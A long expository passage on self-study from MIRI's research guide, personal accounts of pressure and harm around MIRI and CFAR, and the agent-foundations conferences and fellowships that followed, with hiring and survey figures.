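Soares is one of the better examples. A MIRI researcher who joined in 2015 believed he had learned a lot of his mathematics from many of the books on MIRI's list. But MIRI hired him after meeting him at a workshop, so the books were probably necessary but not enough.

Alex Turner, who posted online as TurnTrout, followed the guide in public. From 2018, in a series called *Becoming Stronger* and described as "My journey through the MIRI research guide", he reviewed the books one by one, covering set theory, AI, linear algebra, statistics and analysis. He tied for first place with Garrabrant and Demski in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for alignment research. This shows that someone could work through the books and soon do research that the judges rated as highly as MIRI's. It is harder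 to say how much the books helped, since a person who reads and reviews so many mathematics books in his own time is unusually determined to begin with.

Other reports are more modest. When a reader asked how long it would take a decent programmer, studying two hours a day, to understand a technical MIRI paper, someone answered that they had started the year in roughly that position and could now work through logical induction. *A few thoughts on my self-study for alignment research* describes choosing whatever sounded interesting from MIRI's guide and Wentworth's, and getting a basic understanding of why alignment is difficult fastest from the articles on Arbital. It advises others to read some actual results early, if only to learn what kind of mathematics they will need.

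These people all kept going long enough to write about it. Nobody seems to have counted those who gave up after buying the set theory book, so the guides' success rate is unknown.

Advice from MIRI researchers in the *Alignment Research Field Guide* shows that some of them worried people would study instead of doing research. One, who joined in 2015, had read almost none of the listed books. This researcher thought the list was good advice for people who wanted to understand minds from the ground up and would still want to if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty. The advice to anyone planning to spend two years learning all the mathematics before asking MIRI for a job was to talk to someone there first.

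That was sound advice, because MIRI's needs changed while Soares's guide received only light updates after 2015. A student who began two years of logic in early 2017 would have finished when MIRI was hiring mainly engineers, whom it did not expect to know its research beforehand. One who began in mid-2020 would have finished when MIRI was hiring less and referring questions to Shlegeris, who by then worked elsewhere.

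## Accounts of pressure and harm around MIRI and CFAR

People who joined MIRI, or spent much time around CFAR, often worked, socialized and lived with others from the same group in and around Berkeley. Some of them later wrote that this had harmed them. The evidence is mostly personal recollections published years afterwards, and people who were there disagree about much of it.

### Jessica Taylor's account

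The fullest account is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had defended its theoretical approach when its research forum opened. In October 2021 a former member of Leverage Research, a Bay Area organization, described how its use of psychological techniques on its own people had hurt her. A commentator remarked that established rationalist groups had norms that prevented such things. Taylor replied that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

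Taylor had turned down a machine learning job at Google to work at MIRI for less pay. She enjoyed the early work and counted reflective oracles and logical induction among her best research. By her account, the atmosphere changed in 2017, when many people around her, including MIRI's and CFAR's leaders, began to expect human-level AI much sooner. She had heard that a prominent researcher was persuading people it would arrive in 5 to 15 years.

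MIRI became secretive. Taylor wrote that researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their projects to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion among rationalists would bring it sooner. One person in the community told her that if she doubted AI would arrive soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whom to believe. Taylor added that Yudkowsky himself would reject this reasoning.

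Her social life offered little relief, since she spent much of it on "debugging", in which one person helps another find and change unhelpful habits of thought. She felt that senior people could debug junior ones but not the reverse. Some of her closest friendships, including one with a housemate, grew out of a shared interest in self-improvement. She felt that she and others had grown distant from family and old friends who did not see why the work mattered, and she came to believe that solving the alignment problem was uniquely her job.

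In October 2017 Taylor had a mental health crisis. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and four years later she had not fully recovered. She had been taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several problems at once, but the drugs mostly made them worse. During the crisis she believed that she could destroy things through subtle movements of her mind. She suggested this was unsurprising after more than a year of being encouraged to think that a blog post might destroy the world. She wrote that at least three other people in the immediate social circle had entered psychiatric hospitals, and that at least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

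Taylor warned against blaming individuals and said she was not sad to have chosen MIRI, since she had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her.

### What others who were there replied

Soares thought Taylor was honestly reporting her memories, but felt that she had misunderstood him in several conversations. She had written that he often spoke of the need for a plan to save the world, in which a small group might use a limited AI to take control of the world. He answered that this plan was his best concrete example and that he was not very confident in it. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, and that Taylor had perhaps heard "MIRI". She thanked him and linked to his correction from her post.

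Salamon first commented that the post spoke for her. Adam Scholl, a CFAR instructor, objected that this made CFAR look like Leverage. He wrote that CFAR had never required staff to promise not to criticize it, and that in his experience they criticized it more often than they praised it. He described debugging among staff as rare, voluntary and fairly equal, and said the training for workshop mentors included extensive advice on avoiding psychological harm. Another person, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, said it was easy to decline a session with Salamon and estimated that they had a deep conversation of this kind with her about once every four months.

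Salamon accepted most of Scholl's corrections, but thought he had understated how many people debugging had affected and how badly it had sometimes gone, especially in the early years. One early staff member had left for a mental institution, and she thought CFAR's handling of debugging and job trials had plausibly contributed, along with other stress at work and an existing condition. She guessed that the harm per staff member in those years was about a tenth of that in the worst part of Leverage, and that most people at CFAR had suffered little or none. Her admission is stronger evidence than the denials, because she had led CFAR and had reason to play down the harm.

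The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a different cause for the hospital stays. He wrote that Taylor had left out that she belonged to a circle around a man who had once worked at MIRI and had become a severe critic of it. Alexander believed that this circle made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, encouraged them to take drugs, and discouraged them from seeking treatment. He thought that most or all of the people in crisis had belonged to this circle or to a group that had split from it. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Another person who had a crisis in 2017 wrote that the man had nothing to do with causing it. After talking to the man, who rejected the accusation, Alexander reported that they agreed only that a cluster of related crises had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community.

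Readers found Alexander persuasive. According to Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), her post had more than 200 points before he commented. By December it had 61, and his comment had 382. Taylor pointed out that people had mocked Leverage for fearing that its members could plant harmful ideas in one another's minds, yet readily believed that one man could bring on a breakdown by talking to people.

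Both explanations may be partly right. Taylor wrote in her post that she was working with the man at the time, and his circle drew on people MIRI and CFAR had brought together. Serious mental illness often first appears in early adulthood, the age of many people in this community. Nobody has published a count of the community's members, so it is impossible to say whether four hospital stays were more than one would expect.

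### A misconduct case that CFAR mishandled

CFAR's failure in another case is much better documented because CFAR published its own review. In September 2018 several people publicly accused a man in the Berkeley community of abusing his partners. CFAR judged the accusations credible. It had accepted him as a participant at two workshops and as a volunteer or contractor at three other events, including the first MIRI summer program in 2015 and the 2017 European camp for teenagers.

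At the camp, the man wanted to invite a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. He persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had already decided not to go. The student later said that no harm had come of it. CFAR kept the man away from youth programs afterwards but still let him attend other events, which it later considered a mistake.

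In January 2018 one of his former partners complained to a panel of one employee and two outside volunteers that CFAR had set up to decide who could come to its events. In April the panel advised against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agreed. To protect privacy, the panel had left out of its report that the complaint was about abuse. CFAR's leaders later admitted that the report should have made them suspicious anyway, since it repeated the man's own story about himself almost word for word.

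CFAR found that it had spent a great deal of time improving its classes and very little vetting volunteers and guests. It had also relied on its staff's judgment of people, which failed when someone set out to manipulate them. CFAR disbanded the panel. In November 2018 it permanently banned the man and began tightening its standards for staff and volunteers, and the employee who had passed on the request at the camp left. New rules made it easier for an employee to veto an invitation.

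One critic noted that the full review appeared six months after the first apology, though CFAR must already have known in September about the man's work for it and the events at the camp. The critic wanted an outside body to check whether the reforms had worked. Scholl, the review's lead author, said that he and Salamon had spent hundreds of hours on the matter and had tried hard not to protect CFAR's reputation. The review is unusually frank, but the delay made it easy to suspect that they had protected it. An outside check would have been a good idea, because CFAR had just learned how badly its own panel could fail.

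### Salamon on why the training fell short

In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped on methods that help people think about hard problems. She called the essay guesswork. One difficulty was that people who change how their minds work also change the faculties they would need to notice that the change was a mistake.

Another was that CFAR mostly kept classes that participants liked and that seemed to change them, without checking enough whether the classes helped anyone solve problems in the outside world. She had hoped that AI safety work would provide this check, but it took too long to find out whether a technique had helped. She could see much sooner whether a technique moved people toward AI safety careers or made them likely to defer to MIRI.

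Salamon's main example is "internal double crux", which applies CFAR's method for settling disagreements to one person's conflicting views. A programmer might accept the argument that AI may be catastrophic within his lifetime, but still plan his life as if it will not be. He would hold a conversation between the two views until he reached a view that reconciled them. Salamon based the technique partly on how mathematicians read textbooks. They check that a proof is sound, then keep questioning themselves until they also see why the theorem has to be true.

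CFAR put many people through a 90-minute version of the exercise about AI risk, and featured it prominently in the summer program and the workshops for computer scientists. Salamon wrote that this was largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She came to suspect that it often let the more articulate part of a person overpower the less articulate part, even when the articulate part was wrong. One man who had burned out on AI safety work did the exercise with her, found that he was no longer worried, went back to the work, and burned out again a year or so later.

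A burned-out person might have gone back anyway, and a handful of stories is too few to tell how often the technique misled people. But Salamon invented the technique, so she was criticizing her own work. By her account, CFAR favored at least one important technique because it led people to the staff's own conclusions, although she had sincerely meant to help people think for themselves. The lawyer who objected to the 2016 change of focus had feared that CFAR would do this.

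MIRI's secrecy added to the problem. Because the staff could not describe MIRI's private research to computer scientists, Salamon tried to make the workshops impressive, so that participants could judge the research by the quality of the thinking they saw there. This was a poor substitute for knowing about the research itself, since people can be impressive in conversation and still be working on an idea that will fail.

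### Which explanations the evidence supports

Critics most often blame the mixing of personal confidences with power over people's jobs, and this explanation has the best support. Taylor noted that therapists normally treat strangers, whereas a CFAR colleague who helped someone with a private problem might also have a say in that person's future there. Milchior, the applicant whose workshop doubled as a job interview, described the same conflict. In *What’s going on at CFAR?*, Salamon wrote that the techniques were good when people chose freely to use them, but dubious when someone used them to push a colleague to work harder on a project that the person pushing cared about. But CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, and friendship and management overlap in most organizations of that size. The overlap also did not trap everyone, since one former employee found it easy to refuse.

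Fear about AI also seems to have put people under strain. Salamon described constant fear, and wrote that many staff worked more than 60 hours a week between 2012 and 2020. But people who worry a lot may be more likely to choose such work, and the fear may have been justified. The estimate Taylor heard in 2017 extended to about 2032, so events have not refuted it. Whether AI was coming soon doesn't settle whether colleagues should have discouraged her from writing about it. MIRI had a reasonable case for keeping methods of building AI private, but an estimated date doesn't reveal how to build it, and keeping quiet about the estimate mostly protected it from criticism.

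Harm from the community's dependence on one city and a few funders is harder to show. Anyone who fell out with MIRI or CFAR risked losing friends, work and perhaps housing, and Taylor wrote that worries about public relations kept much criticism of the community's institutions offline. Most of CFAR's donations before 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave partly because it recruited for MIRI. Salamon agreed that finding staff for MIRI was about 60% of CFAR's work in its last few years before the pandemic. However, none of these accounts describes a funder asking anyone to keep quiet, and Open Philanthropy published its doubts about both organizations while funding them. Most small research fields also have few employers and donors.

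### CFAR since 2020

CFAR did little in public after its 2020 sabbatical. In autumn 2022 it ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic. *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) describes a short program at a summer camp that hosted many unrelated activities, unlike CFAR's usual isolated retreats.

In September 2025, CFAR announced its return in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, and asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality because it no longer wanted to seem like the only one. *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* describes that month's workshop as CFAR's first main workshop since 2022. Another followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced a third in the Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October.

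The format is still four and a half days in a shared house with about 25 guests, and about two thirds of the classes are old ones. The instructors now work very part-time, so that neither their income nor their sense of purpose depends on CFAR. The workshops no longer aim to recruit people for AI safety. Prices run from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and guests can ask for a refund if they decide two weeks later that the workshop was not worth it. Salamon thought the November workshop had been free of the old pressure on guests, though this is the organizers' own reading of one workshop. In one exercise, guests took turns of about ten minutes directing a partner who helped with whatever they had chosen to work on. Similar exercises had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked, but by the organizers' account this one was the most popular activity of the event.

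The workshop lost about $28,400. At the end of 2025 CFAR had $129,000, enough for about four months. Salamon wrote that she would rather close CFAR than go back to raising money the old way.

Residential retreats may carry risks of their own. In its announcement, CFAR advised people with a history of certain serious mental illnesses to stay away or talk to their psychiatrist first, because there was some evidence that meditation retreats, philosophy books and its own workshops could trigger an episode. Past participants gave high ratings, but a satisfaction survey can easily miss a rare and serious harm.

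Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR curriculum director who left in 2019, publicly advised people not to attend its workshops. He argued that participants are vulnerable when they spend days reconsidering their goals and habits in an isolated place with instructors of higher status. He had seen some staff put their own aims ahead of participants' interests without always saying so, and he did not trust them to have changed. He thought more than 95% of participants had not been affected. He declined to give details because he did not want to damage relationships in the community. Another commenter replied that, without details, nobody could answer the accusation against CFAR.

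Salamon told prospective donors about Sabien's objection and about quieter doubts among her friends and former colleagues. She wanted anyone who objected to be able to decline to give, so she also wrote that CFAR was considering bringing back the employee who had left after the incident at the teenagers' camp. A guest wrote *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* because there was surprisingly little online about what happens at the workshops.

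## Conferences and fellowships run by others, 2020 to 2026

The pandemic stopped MIRI's summer program and its workshops for computer scientists in 2020. MIRI later withdrew from agent foundations research, and in 2024 it closed MIRIx. People outside MIRI and CFAR gradually built replacements. By 2026 these included a large annual conference in Berkeley, a smaller one in Pittsburgh, a month-long course and several paid fellowships.

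Before that, newcomers mostly had to rely on programs that covered all of AI safety. MATS places them with experienced researchers for a few months. In AI Safety Camp, a project leader recruits a small team for about three months. PIBBSS brings in people from fields that study intelligent behavior, such as biology, physics and philosophy. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, was a MATS scholar and also led a project at AI Safety Camp. His team spent most of the three months learning about AI safety and agent foundations, which left too little time for research. He still thought the project had helped the participants, and he wanted to try again with money to pay people.

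### Conferences in Berkeley and Pittsburgh

The first large gathering was ILIAD, in late August and early September 2024. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) described it in *Announcing ILIAD* as a conference on alignment with a mathematical focus. About 120 people came to Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that the LessWrong team runs. Tickets were free, and people could ask for help with travel or housing. The organizers received many more applications than they had places. They did not name their funders in the invitation.

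Agent foundations was one of five tracks. Daniel Herrmann, who later reviewed Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, led it. Tom Everitt, once the contact for MIRIx in Canberra, led a track on causal models of agents' incentives. John Wentworth, who had written several posts on the 2019 writing day, led one on how the different approaches fit together. The other two tracks came from outside MIRI's tradition.

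One of them was computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered. It concerns what a system has to remember to predict a process as well as possible. Suppose a coin is fair except that it never lands heads twice in a row. The best possible predictor needs to remember only whether the last toss was heads, however many tosses it has seen. Researchers can look inside a trained neural network for the memory that the theory predicts.

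The other was singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which helps explain which of many possible solutions a learning system will favor. Suppose a network has two solutions that fit its data perfectly, and moving one parameter a distance *w* away produces an error of *w*² near the first and *w*⁴ near the second. If errors up to 0.0001 are acceptable, the parameter can move by 0.01 from the first solution and by 0.1 from the second, so ten times as many settings work near the second. If the limit is 0.00000001, a hundred times as many work. A learner that weighs all settings by how well they fit will therefore favor the second solution. This bears on Filan's question to Hubinger about how to predict what kind of network training will produce.

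Four of the 11 speakers confirmed in the invitation, Garrabrant, Kosoy, Everitt and Wentworth, had come through MIRI's venues. Others, such as Crutchfield and the Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet, had established their research elsewhere.

ILIAD was about ten times the size of a MIRI research workshop. It was an "unconference", where participants could propose and lead their own sessions alongside a program of organized ones. This size and format make it easier to meet researchers from other schools, but a dozen people are less likely to spend the whole week on one problem than at a MIRI workshop.

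The meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh are closer to MIRI's model. The organizers of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* planned for 30 to 40 people, with talks and small-group sessions. Many subjects would have been familiar at a MIRI workshop ten years earlier, including updateless decision theory and reasoning with limited resources. Others, such as inner alignment and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, had since grown out of work by people in MIRI's circle. The invitation included an in-joke urging applicants to "never give in to acausal blackmail".

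*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes the meeting as the third in its series. One of its subjects was bounded optimality, the study of the best a program can do with limited computing power. This partly answers a critic's 2015 complaint that MIRI studied ideal reasoners no computer could run.

| Five-day meeting | Place | Participants | Main subjects |
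| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILIAD, August to September 2024 | Berkeley | about 120 | agent foundations, causal incentives, computational mechanics, singular learning theory |
| Agent Foundations, March 2025 | Pittsburgh | 30 to 40 planned | decision theory, embedded agency, natural abstractions, inner alignment |
| ODYSSEY (second ILIAD), August 2025 | Berkeley | over 100 | as in 2024, with AI debate and the oversight of capable systems |
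| Agent Foundations, March 2026 | Pittsburgh | about 35 planned | decision theory, learning theory, world models, causality, logical induction |
| AENEID (third ILIAD), August 2026 | Berkeley | 150 to 200 planned | as in 2025 |

*Announcing ILIAD2* and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* describe events that kept the free tickets and the unconference format. ILIAD's listed speakers for ODYSSEY included Critch, Richard Ngo, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute.

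### The first conference papers

The organizers also wanted papers from ILIAD, for reasons Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) gave in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. Some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy and kept reinventing existing ideas, while some alignment researchers thought academics were slow, too respectful of credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, thought there was a lot of truth on both sides. They hoped to bring the two groups together with a conference followed by a journal, a combination that had helped establish game theory and cybernetics.

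The first issue contained nine papers and came out eight months after the conference, a delay the editors called "silly". They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and it was hard to apply a consistent standard. But the editors received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and thought the overall quality was good.

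For the second issue, the editors aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and twice that for an excellent one, plus $100 for the reviewer who wrote the summary. They would also post submissions publicly during review and pay anyone who sent in a useful review. As on a forum, the people most interested in a piece of work could then comment on it without waiting for an editor to invite them. The editors were also willing to take papers that an ordinary journal might not consider new. When a reader asked about a paper comparing definitions of "agent", they said they would love to have one. Riedel later took some of these ideas to the Alignment Journal.

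### How one Dovetail fellowship worked

In September 2024 Altair posted *Work with me on agent foundations*. He had a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and described the position as anything from an internship to a postdoc. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and a member of his AI Safety Camp team joined them. The project became a research group called Dovetail. In early 2025 Altair reviewed its first months in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*.

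Some applicants already belonged to the community around agent foundations and LessWrong, while others seemed to him to be applying for anything connected with AI. He turned down people who were not really interested in agent foundations, whose interests were too far from his, or who knew too little mathematics. MIRI had looked for the strongest mathematicians it could find, but he rejected some applicants as too advanced for him to help, because he was a single mentor without a doctoral program or a team behind him.

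The fellows earned $25 an hour and chose their own hours. By mid-February Altair had paid them about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work, or about six full-time weeks each. The group met weekly and talked on a private chat server with a few outside researchers. The fellows also began to meet and read papers and textbooks together without being asked, much as MIRIx groups had done.

One of their subjects was Wentworth's work on "natural latents". If two people each toss the same bent coin 1,000 times, the coin's bias accounts for everything their results have in common, and either person could estimate it from their own tosses alone. A natural latent is a hidden quantity with both properties. Wentworth hopes that different minds will settle on the same natural latents, because people could then match an AI system's concepts to their own.

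During the fellowship, the group published eight posts on LessWrong. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results, and two set out ideas that the fellows had not yet expressed mathematically. Altair encouraged the explanations because writing one shows people what they don't yet understand, though he knew it took time away from new research.

The fellows wrote no papers because, in Altair's view, they had no results yet. He had seen three-month projects at AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS lead to papers, but mostly when the participants could train a small model and run an experiment, or when the leader was a professor with a laboratory and many half-finished ideas. Agent foundations seemed to take longer. He also blamed himself. He could not keep up with four people's technical work, and wrote that "in 3 years of research I have not produced a result". He had let each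 fellow choose a project, so they worked together less than they might have. He wished he had asked them to present their projects to one another after a few weeks.

Altair's explanation is plausible, since MIRI's researchers needed six months to turn the central idea of logical induction into a paper. But one small group's experience is weak evidence about how long the research must take. Altair acknowledged that other people had produced comparable results in three months, and that trying harder to produce papers might lead to more results.

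He extended the fellowship by several months. In 2025 Dovetail received a new grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Altair and Alfred Harwood used it to offer ten-week fellowships to groups of about four to six people, at first with the possibility of a full year.

Applicants to Dovetail's 2026 fellowship had a 20-minute conversation and then an hour-long interview, in which both sides looked for possible projects. They then spent six to ten hours writing a proposal, for which Dovetail paid £200. The process took about two weeks. Fellows earned £30 an hour, or £12,000 for ten full-time weeks, and met two to five times a week.

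Altair and Harwood expected fellows to need about six weeks to see how agent foundations ideas related to the research problems, which left four weeks of a ten-week fellowship. They did not expect major results in that time, but they now required a written report and encouraged a talk.

### A problem Dovetail works on

Much of Dovetail's research is about what it means for an agent to contain a model of its world. A result from control theory, the engineering study of machines that keep something steady, gives a simple case. Suppose a car's cruise control adds 10 units of throttle for every kilometer per hour that the car falls below its set speed. On a steady hill that requires 20 extra units, the car settles 2 kilometers per hour below that speed, because the control adds throttle only when the car is too slow.

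A better control keeps adding throttle while the car is below its set speed, and keeps what it has added once the car reaches that speed. The car then holds its speed exactly, and the control has, in this limited sense, learned how much extra throttle the hill requires. According to the internal model principle, roughly, any controller that cancels a disturbance exactly, and still does so when the rest of the system changes a little, must contain something that can reproduce the disturbance.

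If a similar theorem held for advanced AI agents, researchers would know that the agents contained a model of the world to look for. Altair tried to hire contractors to write the proofs of the principle and a related theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Many people were interested, but he concluded that it would cost far more than it was worth.

### Iliad's course and fellowships

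By 2026 the largest organizer was Iliad, which calls itself an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in AI alignment. It runs the Berkeley and Pittsburgh conferences. With PIBBSS it had also offered a six-week research residency for mathematicians and physicists, who could attend in London or remotely. Participants worked with mentors on a research proposal and received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, according to Effective Altruism's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*.

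In 2026 Iliad replaced the residency with a taught course, the Iliad Intensive, and three months of mentored research, the Iliad Fellowship, as it explained in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*. The organizers wanted people who might be doing a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but did not require the degree. Someone who asked whether a physics degree and some courses with proofs would be enough was told that they were sufficient and that Claude could fill in the rest.

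The course takes about four weeks, with a new subject each day. Around 20 people helped write it, and Iliad published the lessons and exercises as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*. Agent foundations gets one day of about twenty, covering Löb's theorem, self-trust, logical induction, functional and updateless decision theory, and newer work on the physics of optimization. Most of MIRI's agenda is now one topic among many, alongside reinforcement learning, interpretability and AI debate. A day is too short to learn logical induction properly, but far more mathematicians will now hear of it.

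The day begins with an argument for describing agents by a utility function, a single numerical score they try to maximize. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can charge them a penny for each swap around this cycle until they run out of money. According to the course materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it has consistent preferences that a utility function can represent.

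A reader who had written about this argument objected that the conclusion is too strong. An agent might slightly prefer a vacation in Rome with a free breakfast to the same vacation without it, but be unable to compare either with a new bicycle. No single score fits these preferences. If being unable to choose means that two scores are equal, the bicycle must score the same as both vacations, but the vacations must score differently from each other. Such an agent might swap the vacation with breakfast for the bicycle, then the bicycle for the vacation without breakfast, and end up worse off than it began. But it can avoid this loss without having a utility function, by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up.

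The objection matters because much of MIRI's early research relied on expected utility. Iliad published the lessons, which gave outsiders a chance to correct them, as members of MIRI's forum had corrected one another's posts.

Participants in the April course largely liked it and recommended it to others. Iliad acknowledged that the teaching was uneven and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics.

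Iliad then expanded quickly, scheduling six courses and five groups of fellows to start in 2026, some in London and others in the San Francisco Bay Area. Course participants receive $5,000 for travel and housing, and fellows in London that autumn were to get $6,000 a month. The organizers said in *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* they would select people by "estimated mathematical strength". MIRI, by contrast, had also looked for engineers who shared its concerns about AI.

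### What the new organizers kept and dropped

Many of MIRI's people took part in the new programs. Garrabrant and Wentworth spoke at the conferences, and Altair had been a MIRI fellow. Dalcy Ku, who was in Altair's first group of fellows, had been an Atlas fellow in 2023 and is one of the few people documented as moving from the programs for teenagers into agent foundations. The organizers also kept posting unfinished work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they advertised most of their programs.

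These programs did not keep CFAR's classes. The Iliad course includes nothing like double crux or circling, and its students spend their time doing mathematics, programming and discussing research. This removes one source of the pressure that Milchior described at MIRI's workshop.

MIRI had used its events to find staff, and most of the people it trained could hope for a job in agent foundations only at MIRI. ILIAD's speakers came from several universities and small research organizations, so people who attended could find opportunities at more than one place. But Iliad's growth could recreate some of the old dependence. A newcomer may now take its course, become one of its fellows, attend its conferences and receive further support from it, and would then have reason to avoid falling out with its staff.

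The money also comes from more places. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first Dovetail fellowship, and a British government agency paid for the later ones. The UK's AI Security Institute has also begun funding alignment research in general. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it announced the first grants from a £27 million fund. Little of that may go to agent foundations, but it is much more than most of the earlier programs had.

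### Money, mentors and jobs

The small programs remained financially insecure even with more funders. Altair wrote that the quality of his applicants "blew him away" and that he wished he had more money to give them. He opened an account for small donations but asked people who worked in AI safety not to contribute, since the field would lose part of the money to taxes and fees. The ARIA grant allowed Dovetail to hire more people but required applicants for the 2026 fellowship to live in the UK and finish by mid-August. Iliad was large enough to look for a full-time employee to apply for grants and manage its relations with the research groups it was helping to start.

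Experienced mentors were at least as scarce as money. Strong students can learn a lot from lecture notes, but fellows still need someone who can tell whether a new definition is worth pursuing. Altair had difficulty following four projects, and anyone with ten would have more. Iliad can spread the teaching among many specialists, but each of them has to take time from research. Iliad reported that applications for the course had grown tenfold with each round since April, when about 40 people applied and 16 got in. It was hiring teaching staff to keep up.

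Fellows also have no clear next step. The Alignment Journal pointed out in its plans that workshops do not provide the formal publications that academic careers require, so a fellow who has spent three months writing forum posts may have little to show a university. Iliad's answer is to extend some fellowships and help start new research groups, and it planned to hire someone to keep in touch with former participants. Altair wanted to employ people full time for at least a year. These plans are sensible but depend on the same uncertain funding as the fellowships.

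### Whether theory can matter in time

In 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel, an organizer of Iliad's conferences, wrote that AI systems might already be improving themselves and that superintelligence could arrive by Christmas if companies kept racing. He admitted that this was faster than any published forecast. If he is right, a mathematician who begins learning the subject in the autumn would probably be too late to help.

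Iliad drew the opposite conclusion when it announced extra groups of fellows, arguing that because little time was left, it was better to bring people into the field sooner. Two of these groups were to start in November and December and finish in February and March 2027, after the Christmas that Gietelink Oldenziel had in mind. He had called his forecast plausible, not certain, so this is not a contradiction, and the fellowships could still be useful if AI takes longer. In Altair's experience, however, a newcomer needs most of three months to get started, so a 14-week fellowship will usually train a researcher rather than produce research. That seems worthwhile if at least a few years are left, but a poor use of a mentor's time if only months are left.

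Another reply is that experiments cannot replace theory. In the course materials, Iliad justifies teaching agent foundations by saying that people must reason about superintelligent agents before any exist and before anyone can learn from mistakes. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel conceded that today's more capable models guide theory and allow very useful tests, and thought much of the field had good reason to move toward experiments. But a test on a current system may reveal little about a much more capable one, as Jessica Taylor also argued when MIRI opened its forum. This is a reason to want a theory, though it doesn't show that one is likely soon.

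Iliad was also trying to speed up the research itself. In 2026 it advertised for someone to run its work on automating research and for engineers to build the tools. If AI systems could do much of the mathematics, newcomers might contribute sooner by stating problems and judging answers. However, deciding which definitions capture the real problem has always been the slowest part of agent foundations to learn, and it is also the hardest to check.

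## What the counts and surveys show about recruitment

Organizers adding courses and fellowships in 2026 assume that such programs turn people into researchers. Most of the evidence comes from MIRI's own hiring figures and a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey.

### Hiring rates

MIRI held eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 but did not publish how many people came. Salamon said a workshop had about 15 participants, which would make about 120 for the year. If every workshop had drawn 23 people, as CFAR's 2016 trial event did, the total would have been 184. MIRI hired one participant and took on four as interns, or less than 1% and about 3% of the lower total.

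MIRI added five more research staff in 2019. If all five had been among the ten or so participants it considered good prospects, the 2018 workshops would have led to six hires, or 5% of participants. The real number was probably lower, since MIRI also hired from its internships.

A rate this low can still be worthwhile. MIRI did not publish the cost of the workshops, but in 2018 it spent about $950,000 more than it had planned, of which about $525,000 went on internships, retraining grants and the new office. If the remaining $425,000 or so all went on AIRCS, the workshops cost about $3,500 per participant, and between $70,000 and $425,000 per hire. These figures are rough, because some of the money went on salaries and legal fees, and the original plan may have included some workshops. But an employer that expects to keep a rare kind of engineer for several years might well pay $70,000 to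 find one.

The count also leaves out participants who joined other safety organizations. MIRI did not say how many did, but a fair measure of the workshops' success would include them.

MIRI's events for mathematicians had higher rates.

| Program | Participants | Later joined MIRI's research staff | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research workshops, 2013 | 35 | at least 3 | 9% |
| Introductory workshops, 2015 | 40 from outside MIRI | at least 3 | 8% |
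| Research internships, 2018 | 9 | at least 1 | 11% |
| AIRCS, 2018 | about 120 | 1 to 6 | 1% to 5% |

With so few hires, one more or fewer would noticeably change any of these rates. The table also lists Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat as successes of the 2015 workshops, though all three had come through MIRIx groups. Adding up the successes each program could claim would count Garrabrant several times.

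### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on risks to humanity's long-term future or were interested in doing so. It asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had mostly come to the advisers' attention since 2017. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, and each received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Open Philanthropy reported that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities.

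The survey asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do. They first named the four most important factors of any kind, then rated 34 organizations, authors and discussion sites, including MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong. Open Philanthropy gave an organization 1 point if it had slightly helped someone, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts if it had hindered them. Someone who said that CFAR had both slightly hindered and helped them would add 1 point to its score, the average of −1 and 3. Open Philanthropy also calculated results that gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable.

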